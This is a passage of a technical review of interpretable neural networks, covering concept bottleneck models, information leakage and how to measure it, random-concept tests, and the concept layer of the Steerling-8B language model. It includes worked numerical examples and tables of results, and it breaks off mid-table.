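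None of the surveyed papers directly addressed safety and practical use, but some showed how prototypes can expose a network's faults. A PIP-Net trained to tell benign from malignant skin lesions learned a prototype for coloured patches that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. No doctor would accept such a patch as a reason to call a lesion benign, but displaying the prototype correctly revealed that the network had learned to use it.

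Users can then remove the prototype. In *But that's not why* (2022), people rejected prototypes that showed background, and the network learned replacements. The first round revealed between 38 and 77 background prototypes. After five rounds almost none remained, and accuracy had fallen by less than 3%. However, Elhadri and colleagues warn that such feedback can make a network less accurate if people reject useful features they don't recognise, and that misleading or hostile feedback can corrupt the network.

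## Layers of named concepts and the extra information their scores carry

A user of ProtoPNet has to guess whether a matched patch stands for a colour, a shape or a texture. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem by using a fixed list of concepts, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", which people choose before training and use to label the training images. The network learns to predict these concepts, and its output head computes the final label from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, after it had fallen behind ordinary neural networks in accuracy.

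### Two losses and three ways to train

Each training example consists of an input x, its k concept labels c and the correct answer y. The prediction again has the form f(g(x)), with g as the encoder and f as the output head. Koh and colleagues build such a network from an ordinary one by resizing a layer to k units, one per concept, and adding a second loss. The task loss L_Y measures the error in the final prediction, and the concept loss L_C measures the errors in the concepts. They compare three ways of training:

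- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concept labels. Separately, f learns to predict y from the correct concept labels, and receives g's predictions only when the network is in use.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, as above. Then f learns to predict y from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** g and f learn together by minimising L_Y + λ Σ_j L_{C_j}, where λ sets how much the concept errors count.

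Joint training produces an ordinary network when λ is close to zero and approaches sequential training when λ is very large. Only joint training lets errors in the final answer change what the concept units encode.

### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. In one, the network graded arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had scored, such as the narrowing of the joint space. In the other, it used 112 attributes to identify the 200 bird species in the CUB photographs. The attribute labels were unreliable, so they replaced them with a majority vote for each species. For example, if more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow received that label.

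| Network | Knee grade, typical error | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy on knees, and with sequential training it needed only a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On birds, it raised the error by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 points with the other two methods.

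The concept predictions were also fairly accurate, with about 3% of bird attributes wrong. When Koh and colleagues instead tried to recover the attributes from an ordinary network's internal vectors, 9% were wrong. They also tried to predict the radiologists' concepts for the knee X-rays from SENN's learned representation, which worked no better than an ordinary network's.

Named concepts can also make a network less dependent on irrelevant cues. Koh and colleagues pasted images of each bird species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing. The ordinary network then misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Several species share each attribute, so the bottleneck learned each attribute against several backgrounds. Koh and colleagues caution that another choice of concepts might not have this benefit.

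The most accurate bird network in the study, with an error of 16.2%, predicted the attributes alongside the species. Changing a predicted attribute in that network does not change the predicted species, just as deleting SelfExplain's phrase lists would not change its labels.

### Correcting a concept by hand

In a bottleneck, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change that concept's value, and the output head then recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by copying the correct concept labels into the concept layer. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent network had the lowest error, because its output head had learned from correct concepts.

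Corrections were harder to make on birds because, after sequential or joint training, the output head receives logits, and no particular logit means "present". Koh and colleagues used a value near the top of the concept's usual range for "present" and one near the bottom for "absent". They also corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours. Corrections improved the independent and sequential networks but not the joint one, which was the most accurate bottleneck before correction. A joint network that passed on probabilities instead of logits improved more with corrections, but its error before any correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint network that passed on logits.

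One knee network even made slightly worse predictions when it was given the correct concepts. Koh and colleagues had trained it jointly with λ = 0.01, so concept errors added little to the training loss, and its concept values had drifted from the radiologists' labels.

The bird results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, because they are based on the assumptions that people never misidentify an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike. Under these assumptions, a full set of corrected attributes nearly identifies the species.

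### How a score of 0.73 can encode a species

Correct information can make a prediction worse if the concept's score carried something besides the concept. Suppose a network has to distinguish four striped species and its only concept is "striped". The correct concept label is 1 for all four, so an output head that received only this label would have to guess. But the encoder passes on a score, and joint training might lead it to give tigers 0.71, zebras 0.72, okapis 0.73 and numbats 0.74. All four scores correctly indicate stripes. A linear output head can now tell the species apart (the figures are invented):

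| Species | Usual score for "striped" | Weight | Offset | Logit at 0.73 | Logit at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.71 | −3,000 | 2,152.5 | −37.5 | −847.5 |
| Zebra | 0.72 | −1,000 | 722.5 | −7.5 | −277.5 |
| Okapi | 0.73 | 1,000 | −727.5 | **2.5** | 272.5 |
| Numbat | 0.74 | 3,000 | −2,197.5 | −7.5 | **802.5** |

When the score for "striped" is 0.73, the network labels the animal an okapi with a probability above 99.9%. The concept contributes 0.73 × 1,000 = 730 to the okapi's logit. This contribution is exact, but stripes can't be the reason the network chose the okapi over three other striped animals, because the choice depended on the score's second decimal. If a user sets the score to 1 to confirm that the animal is striped, the label changes to "numbat".

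Joint training encourages such codes. With λ = 0.01, scores near 0.73 instead of 1 add only about 0.003 to the loss, while failing to distinguish four equally common species adds 1.39. A real network is unlikely to learn such large weights for one concept, but it can spread the code over many concepts.

Researchers use the term "leakage" for the extra information that concept scores carry. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives an example with two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, but an encoder that recognises a cat might score "fur" slightly above "tail", and do the reverse for a dog. The output head can then distinguish the animals by comparing the scores.

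### Leakage without joint training

Leakage can occur even with sequential training, in which the encoder learns the concepts before the final task plays any part. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained an encoder on handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct answer to both was always "no". They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept probabilities. It was right 69% of the time, although the concept labels alone would have allowed only guessing, at 50%.

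The probabilities were informative because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so a digit that looks slightly like a 4 scores a little higher than one that doesn't. The "4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and trained networks to predict whether at least two were positive. One network had labelled concepts for only two of the signs. The true values of those two signs determine the answer when they match, which happens half the time. Otherwise, both answers are equally likely, so the two signs alone give an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative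 one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The jointly trained network reached 0.999, so its two named scores must also have carried information about the third sign. Each score alone predicted the missing sign with an AUC of about 0.75.

These results limit what we can learn about a concept from how well its score predicts an outcome. In Mahinpei and colleagues' example, a network's score for "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease very well even if tremors themselves are only weakly related to the disease in the data.

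Havasi and colleagues measured how leakage affects the bird task by comparing soft bottlenecks, which pass on probabilities, with hard ones, which pass on only yes or no. For concept accuracy, they counted an image as correct only if all 112 attributes were right.

| Network | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
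| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, with linked concepts | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ = 0.01, the network predicted the right species for 82.1% of the birds but almost never got all of their attributes right. The network with λ = 0.1 is arguably more worrying because its concept accuracy shows no sign of a problem. It predicted the attributes about as well as the sequential network and was nearly 9 points better on species. Havasi and colleagues exposed the leakage by correcting the concepts, which removed the extra information and quickly made both the joint and the sequential networks worse.

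However, the table makes the damage to concept accuracy look larger than it is. The soft independent network and the plain hard one train their concept predictors on the same objective, so leakage can't explain the gap between 48.1% and 68.0%. The soft networks trained for 60 passes through the bird data and the hard one for 150. On Havasi and colleagues' other dataset, of hospital records, both kinds trained for equally long and both had a concept accuracy of 38.7%.

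### Measuring leakage

Accuracy alone can't reveal leakage, so researchers have developed measures that compare the predicted concepts with the correct ones. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses concept-to-label leakage, or CTL, which Parisini and colleagues proposed in 2025:

CTL_i = max(0, I(ĉ_i, y)/H(y) − I(c_i, y)/H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is how much of it a variable removes. The formula subtracts the share that the correct concept c_i removes from the share that the predicted score ĉ_i removes. With four equally common striped species, H(y) is 2 bits. The correct concept "striped" removes none of this uncertainty and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible value. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead measures how many bits of information about the label the scores add once the correct concepts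 are known, which is 2 bits here.

CTL measures one concept at a time, so it could miss the code that compares "fur" with "tail". If both scores vary widely from image to image, neither reveals the species alone. A companion metric, interconcept leakage, measures the extra information that two scores carry about each other. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) avoids the problem by evaluating concepts together. It trains one simple classifier on the correct concepts and another on the predicted ones, and counts any advantage of the second as leakage.

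Low leakage doesn't prove that a network uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score (CTL) of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number. This fits the argument in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that vectors have more room for extra information and so tend to amplify leakage. A third design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. Each figure comes from a single training run.

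The measures are also hard to compute. When scores are continuous, researchers can only estimate the information in them, usually by training another classifier. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affects how stable the result is. They tested their own measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage.

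### Adding named concepts to a trained network

Koh and colleagues' method needs concept labels for the training images, which few datasets have. Post-hoc concept bottlenecks start from a network that someone has already trained. They freeze its encoder, train a small layer that turns the encoder's vector into concept scores, and then train a new output head on those scores. Despite the name, they aren't post-hoc explanations in the usual sense, because the new head replaces the old one and predicts from the concepts. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, compare several ways to obtain the concepts without labelling the task's own images:

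| Design | Where the concepts come from | What links them to images |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, with example images | A separate labelled collection, such as Broden | Pictures that show each concept |
| Post-hoc, with text | Any list of words | CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as vectors in the same space |
| Label-free | A list written by a language model, such as GPT-3 | CLIP's similarity score for each image and concept |
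| VLG-CBM | A similar list | An object detector, Grounding DINO, which marks each concept as present or absent |

These methods save labour but usually lose some accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga notes in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that post-hoc and label-free bottlenecks tend to trail ordinary networks even in the papers that introduced them, which suggests that their concept lists leave out useful information. A residual version of the post-hoc design adds a side channel, which lets information from the encoder reach the output head without passing through the concepts. This can recover information missing from the list, but the concepts then explain only part of the prediction.

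CB-LLM, the language-model bottleneck that Ji and colleagues list, applies the label-free approach to text classification. A language model proposes the concepts, and another model scores how well each text matches them. A text bottleneck's loss of accuracy seems to depend on whether its encoder has already learned the task, as it did with Ranjbar and colleagues' frozen encoders.

### Concepts that mean nothing

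A bottleneck's accuracy need not come from the meaning of its concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept layer with random numbers and trained only the output head. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose towards that of the original network as the number of random "concepts" increased. Bottlenecks with meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size.

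This works because enough random mixtures of an internal vector still contain the vector. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, a_1 = 2 and a_2 = 3, and the original network computes the logit for "tiger" as 3a_1 + a_2 = 9. Now define two arbitrary mixtures and name them "striped" and "furry":

striped = 2a_1 + a_2 = 7

furry = a_1 − a_2 = −1

A new output head can recover the original logit exactly:

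(4/3 × 7) + (1/3 × −1) = 9.33 − 0.33 = 9

The explanation would give "striped" a relevance score of 9.33 for "tiger" and "furry" a score of −0.33. Both scores are correct parts of the sum, and setting "striped" to zero would lower the logit by exactly 9.33. But the names are arbitrary, and swapping them would not change the calculation. A relevance score can therefore pass an intervention test on the concept layer without showing that the named concept had anything to do with the label.

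An encoder's vector usually has hundreds of numbers, but these tend to vary together in a limited number of ways. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that the number of random mixtures needed depends on how many such ways there are. They prove exact recovery only when the vectors lie in a flat subspace.

Their second test checks the concepts directly, using synthetic pictures of single objects. Each object has a known shape, colour and texture, which together define 36 classes. They tried both the trained output head and a fixed one, which applies the correct rule for turning concepts into classes and so can't adapt to misleading scores.

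| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right | Classes right, trained head | Classes right, fixed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Labelled images that look very different | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Correct labels, 25% of them flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained head was almost perfect in every case, so its accuracy does not reveal that some of the concepts are unreliable. A detector that mostly answers "absent" can score high when most concepts are absent, so Grounding DINO's 85% concept accuracy does not show that its concepts are reliable. With the fixed head, accuracy using these concepts was barely better than guessing, which would be right 3% of the time.

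Random labelling errors did little harm because they averaged out during training, but consistent errors don't average out. For example, if the labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the new layer learns to score water as "boat". Grounding DINO's result may be unusually poor here, because it learned from natural photographs and the test used geometric shapes on a white background.

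Other tests also found that concept scores carry extra information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the image or its class, and then retrains the network. A network that depended on the labelled concepts should then do no better than guessing, but the label-free bottleneck leaked strongly because its output head predicted the class from the continuous scores. Mahinpei and colleagues found that random concepts with no real-life meaning captured much of the variation in the data, and that the leakage grew with the number of concepts.

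These experiments show that a bottleneck's accuracy isn't evidence for its explanations. A fairer test would measure how much better the real concepts perform than the same number of random ones. Some named concepts may still be meaningful. Koh and colleagues' knee concepts, for example, closely followed the radiologists' labels.

### Binary concepts and independent training

The most direct remedy is to round each score to yes or no. In the striped example, 0.71 and 0.74 would both become 1, and the code would disappear. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the label. The network classified well with unrounded scores, which must have been due to leakage, and its accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected, when the scores were rounded.

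Hard concepts reduced the accuracy of bird species predictions from 82.7% for the best soft network to 79.5%. Havasi and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the standard bottleneck predicting each concept separately, which means it can't express that an animal with fur won't also have scales. To address this, they predicted the concepts one after another, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account. This raised the accuracy to 81.7%, and corrections worked better than in any other network they tested, but training took more than five times as long as for a soft network.

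Concept scores can still carry extra information after they are rounded to yes or no. Eight yes-or-no concepts have 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) warns that irrelevant hard concepts can leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random hard concepts captured more about handwritten digits than they expected.

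Independent training instead trains the output head only on correct concept labels, so the head has no chance to learn to use extra information encoded in the decimals of the concept scores. The network classifies almost as well if the concepts are complete and accurate, as on the knee X-rays, but much worse if the list is short. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird networks with only 22 concepts. The independently trained one identified 47.6% of the birds, compared with 73.3% for a network that also had 500 unnamed units.

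### Sparse output heads

A sparse output head connects each class to only a few concepts. This shortens explanations and should also make leakage harder, because a head with few connections can't combine dozens of arbitrary scores to rebuild the encoder's vector. It will probably be less accurate on classes that depend on many concepts.

But a few concepts are enough to predict the class if their labels reveal it. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced all the concept names in VLG-CBM with random, meaningless text. In the published examples, the network still predicted the right class from one or two of these concepts. VLG-CBM assigns each class its own list of concepts and looks for them only in training images of that class, so any concept marked "present" reveals the class, whatever the concept is called. Checking every concept in every image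 removes this shortcut but requires far more labelling by the detector.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) limits the combinations differently, by arranging the concepts in a decision tree where each branch point uses only its own small set. With random concepts, the tree reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR10, less than a standard bottleneck with the same number of them. This is still high for meaningless concepts, since guessing would be right 10% of the time.

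### Side channels

The remaining option is to accept that the concept list is incomplete and pass the missing information through a separate side channel, which makes the concept scores less likely to encode it. Koh and colleagues were wary of this because a side channel might also carry information about the named concepts. Correcting the "bone spur" score would then have little effect if the side channel still indicated a bone spur.

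Havasi and colleagues attached side channels of 20 and 100 yes-or-no units to hard bottlenecks. The side channels made up for missing concepts, and corrections to the concepts remained effective. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* cites this work as showing that side channels sacrifice the ability to intervene, but the published experiments don't support that.

Havasi and colleagues also propose a completeness score, which shows how much a network needs its side channel:

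C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

C is the information that the concepts give about the label, divided by the information that the concepts and the image give together. If the concepts provide 3 bits out of 4, C is 0.75. Users who need a full explanation can have the network predict from the named concepts alone, without the information that the side channel extracts from the image, but the predictions are then less accurate.

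An extra unit doesn't necessarily learn the missing concept. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one to a network with named concepts for two of three signs, it didn't consistently represent the third and sometimes carried information about the two named ones. Their network used soft concept scores and was trained jointly, which may explain the difference. The same design choice arises in large language models with concept layers, such as Steerling-8B.

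### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a strict bottleneck has to be inaccurate. On this view, leakage is benign if the extra information covers what the concepts miss (sufficiency) and the information about each named concept stays in the part that a correction changes (localisation). To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalises wrong predictions after all the concepts have been corrected.

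Trained with this loss, the bird network with 22 named and 500 unnamed units became more accurate when users corrected its concepts. It also appeared to use the concepts much as a strict bottleneck does. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in its output head with those of an independent bottleneck. On average, 4.3 matched, compared with 2.0 when the network was trained without the extra loss. Two independent bottlenecks from different training runs shared 4.5.

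This is good evidence that the named concepts matter in that network, but it doesn't show how much they matter compared with everything else. Hundreds of unnamed units with small weights can together outweigh five concepts with large ones, and those units presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict bottleneck with missing concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. That seems true if the aim is to explain the bird's species, but not if it is to explain the network's output. If such a bottleneck confuses two gulls because its list lacks leg colour, its concept values still account for everything the output head used.

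Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that localisation and sufficiency make corrections safe. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, they prove that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired.

Correcting a concept score can make the network's prediction wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that the label is "sick" whenever a spot is present, and that the concept score for "spot" is occasionally wrong. The side channel carries a signal that is 1 whenever the score is wrong, and the output head reverses the score in those cases, so the network's prediction is always right. If a doctor notices a wrong score and corrects it, the signal is still 1, so the output head reverses the corrected score and the prediction becomes wrong.

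Users are also unlikely to check hundreds of concepts, so most real corrections will be partial. Espinosa Zarlenga's loss considers only the case where every concept is correct. Verghese and colleagues found that it reduces harm in that case but doesn't reliably prevent it when users correct only some of the concepts, especially when the list is incomplete. They add a second loss that penalises any increase in error as the number of corrected concepts grows. Together, the losses made harmful corrections much rarer and less severe without reducing accuracy. They define harm as an average over many cases, so a network that meets their standard can still give a worse answer to an individual user who corrects a concept.

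## A concept layer inside a large language model

Espinosa Zarlenga's bird network had 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units. Steerling-8B, the language model that Guide Labs released in February 2026, uses a similar arrangement, with 33,732 named concepts, 101,196 unnamed ones and a residual that holds whatever neither group captures.

In an example from Guide Labs, a user asks, "Should I put all my savings into one stock?" and the model replies with advice about risk and diversification. For part of the reply, the user sees the concepts with the highest relevance scores: "Risk and Danger" (0.017), "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011), "Retail Speculative Trading" (0.0094), "Small Number Representations" (0.0085) and "Second-Person Address" (0.0064). The list seems reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the reply these concepts account for or whether the variables in the network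 match their names.

### Making and checking the labels

Nobody had labelled text with concepts on the scale that a language model needs, so Guide Labs built an automated pipeline called Atlas. It split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million chunks. Most chunks had about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model Mistral Small 3.1 then wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, which produced about 14 million different tags.

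Atlas then grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters. It discarded about 17,000 clusters that Mistral scored as incoherent, had Mistral name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 topics, such as "Infant feeding nutrition" and "Blockchain-based digital assets". Fixed lists of labels for tone, demographic references and alignment brought the total to 33,732. Finally, Guide Labs trained a smaller model to assign these labels and ran it on all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

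Mistral also rated how clearly each label applied to its chunk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts 3.50, but the smaller model's labels averaged only 2.94 on chunks it had not seen before. The last figure matters most because Steerling learned from the smaller model's labels.

People checked a small part of the library. For each of 100 concepts, Guide Labs listed the words that were unusually common in its chunks, using the ratio

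lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "landlord" were one in every 500 words of the chunks about tenancy and one in every 50,000 overall, its lift would be 100. Nine people saw only these word lists, wrote their own names for the concepts and rated how coherent the lists were. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and no coherent concept in 17%.

Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from:

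| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the library's taxonomy | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that Mistral can name a word list about as well as people can. But 34 concepts are only 0.1% of the library. Guide Labs acknowledges that the study tests the naming method and not every concept, that some concepts need expertise the raters may have lacked, and that the raters saw word lists instead of the source documents. The study also didn't involve Steerling. It shows that a name fits the text Atlas grouped together, but the corresponding variable in the network could still have learned something else.

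### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling is a diffusion language model. During training, it learns to fill in masked tokens, and in use it writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, filling each block over several steps. At each position, a transformer encoder produces a vector h of 4,096 numbers, called the hidden state. Two small networks then give every concept a score between 0 and 1. Each concept also has its own learned vector, K_i for a named concept and U_j for an unnamed one. The layer splits the hidden state into three parts:

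k̂ = Σ_i k_i K_i

û = Σ_j u_j U_j

ε = h − k̂ − û

Here k_i and u_j are the concept scores, k̂ is the named part, û is the unnamed part and ε is the residual. The output head receives the sum of the three parts. Because the head is linear, the logit for a token y also splits into three terms:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

W_y contains the output weights for that token. A single named concept adds k_i (K_i·W_y) to the logit, so a concept with a score of 0.8 and a product K_i·W_y of 2 adds 1.6. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each position.

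The decomposition is exact because the residual is simply what remains after subtracting the other two parts. Adding them back gives

k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

This would be true even if the concept vectors were meaningless. Suppose the hidden state is (5, 3) and the output weights for some token are (1, 1), so the logit is 8. Here are two ways to split it:

| | Named part | Unnamed part | Residual | Contributions to the logit |
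|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | (1, 0) | (3, 3) | (1, 0) | 1 + 6 + 1 = 8 |
| Split B | (4, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 |

Both splits are exact, but the named concepts supply little of the logit in split A and most of it in split B. Training alone determines which split the network produces and what the concept vectors mean.

The same identity weakens the claim that predictions pass through the concepts. Guide Labs notes in an appendix that the output head receives a vector identical to h. Deleting the concept layer from the finished model would therefore leave its ordinary predictions unchanged, as deleting SelfExplain's extra layers would. Editing the concepts can change a prediction. If a user sets a score to zero and the residual stays the same, the logit falls by exactly that concept's contribution. If the software recalculated the residual after the edit, the edit would have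 no effect.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) gave an earlier description of the design, without the residual. In that version, the concept layer removes the direct path from the hidden state to the output head, which receives only k̂ + û. Guide Labs later compared the two versions in a network of about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, levelled off at about 31% without the residual, compared with 36% with it. The version without the residual also predicted text less well throughout training, so Guide Labs kept the residual. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, an outside paper from 2026, calls Steerling the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design, and its diagram shows the direct route from input to output that the residual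 creates.

Training randomly omits the residual to discourage dependence on it, 10% of the time in the main run and 30% in a shorter second run. Guide Labs found that removing the residual from the 8B model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This doesn't contradict the test on the smaller network, because the random omission had prepared the 8B model to work without the residual.

### What the losses reward

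Steerling's main training run minimises the sum of four losses:

L = L_LM + λ_1 L_concept + λ_2 L_rec + λ_3 L_indep

All three constants are 1. L_LM measures errors in the predicted tokens, and the other losses shape the concept layer.

The concept loss has to work with labels for whole chunks, which don't show which token expresses a concept. It therefore calculates the probability that concept c appears at least once in the chunk:

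P_c = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_{c,t})

If the concept scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens, P_c is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss rewards a high P_c if the chunk has the label and a low one if it doesn't. But Atlas records only the concepts it finds, so a missing label doesn't confirm that the concept is absent. When Atlas misses a concept, the loss trains Steerling to give that concept low scores in the chunk even though it is present.

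The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed part to match h − k̂_true, where k̂_true is the named part calculated from the labels, so the unnamed concepts learn to reproduce whatever the labelled ones leave out. This makes the residual small, but no term in the loss trains the unnamed concepts to be meaningful to people.

The independence loss penalises only linear correlation between the named and unnamed parts, so they could still share information through nonlinear relationships.

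Guide Labs also trained the output head partly on the correct concept labels, much as Koh and colleagues did in independent training, to discourage leakage. At first, the head always received these labels in place of the network's own scores. The share of labels fell to half by the middle of the main run and to zero by the end of the second run. In a small test, cutting the share to zero early left benchmark performance unchanged but reduced another metric, known concept alignment, from about 3.7 to 2.6.

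Alignment measures whether a concept vector raises the logits of words that fit its name. For example, a concept for academic and commercial publishing raises "ISBN", "Publisher" and "Penguin", but also "engage". Mistral rates the match from 1 to 5, and the final 8B model averages 3.77. The small test shows that benchmark scores can stay the same while concepts lose much of this connection to their names. None of the metrics Guide Labs reports for Steerling directly measures leakage.

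### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions:

1. **Nativeness.** The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. **Agreement.** The relevance scores predict the effect of an intervention. If Δ̂ is the predicted change in the logit and Δ the actual change, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where ξ is a stated tolerance.
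3. **Validity.** Training has prepared the model for such interventions.
4. **Interpretation.** The description of each variable accurately says what it encodes.
5. **Coverage.** The variables together account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

The first three conditions are about whether the numbers match the computation, and the other two are about whether people can learn anything useful from the numbers. Guide Labs adds that the definition doesn't require people to understand every part of the model.

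When a user changes only a concept score, Steerling satisfies agreement exactly. Validity is less certain. To score the words in a prompt, Steerling starts with the vector for a masked token and gradually blends in the vector for the real word, adding up the changes in the output along the way. Training included masks and real words but no blends of the two, so it covered only the ends of this path, although Guide Labs describes the path as running through states the model encountered in training.

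The fourth and fifth conditions also give different results for the unnamed concepts. Guide Labs counts these concepts towards coverage, but they have no descriptions, so they can't satisfy the interpretation condition.

### How much the named concepts contribute

Guide Labs measures coverage with a metric called concept contribution:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The average for Steerling-8B is 0.876. The metric combines the named and unnamed concepts, so this does not mean that concepts people understand account for nearly 88% of each prediction. In split A, where the three terms were 1, 6 and 1, the metric is (1 + 6) / 8 = 0.875, although the named concepts supply only one eighth of the logit. The metric is also 0.875 in split B, where the named concepts supply three quarters.

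Guide Labs has published only the combined figure, first as "over 84%" in February and then as 0.876 in June, so the share of the named concepts alone is unknown. Nothing in the design prevents that share from being large, but there are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and they are trained to capture what the named ones miss. Anyone with the released weights could measure the share, because the formula calculates the named term separately. Removing the unnamed concepts and measuring how much performance falls, as Guide Labs did with the residual, would be another useful test.

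Because the metric uses absolute values, it can also understate the residual's importance. If the named concepts contribute 5, the unnamed ones −4 and the residual 1, the logit is 2. The residual equals half the logit, but the metric is 0.9 because it ignores that the 5 and the −4 mostly cancel out.

The residual, which Guide Labs calls a "small correction term" on its code page, accounts for about 12% of the total on average. In split A, that is as much as all the named concepts together.

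Some unnamed concepts have recognisable meanings. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, typing errors, broken text encoding, numbers written as words, and the word "you" in six languages. Guide Labs believes people could easily discover thousands of them, but even several thousand would be a small fraction of the 101,196. Naming a concept after training also raises the same problem that SENN's users face.

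### Scaling and benchmarks

To find out whether the concept layer makes a model weaker, Guide Labs trained smaller language models with and without it. Some predicted the next token and others filled in masked tokens. For each kind, Guide Labs fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

L(P, D) = L_∞ + A_P / P^α + A_D / D^β

L_∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other constants describe how quickly the loss approaches it. Guide Labs concludes that the layer raises the loss by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases. The formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual 2.72. The difference means that the correct token received roughly 10% less probability than the formula predicted.

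The evidence is weaker for models as large as Steerling. The fixed size of the concept library handicapped the smallest models, where the layer made up about 89% of parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling. This probably made improvement with scale look faster than it was. The main compute budgets for the models with concepts differ by a factor of only 31, although Guide Labs describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these models. Guide Labs did not train an 8B model without the layer, so it could not directly measure how the layer affects performance at that size.

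The interpretability metrics improved with scale in the smaller models. Extrapolating these trends to Steerling gave mixed results:

| Metric | Better if | Predicted for 8B | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
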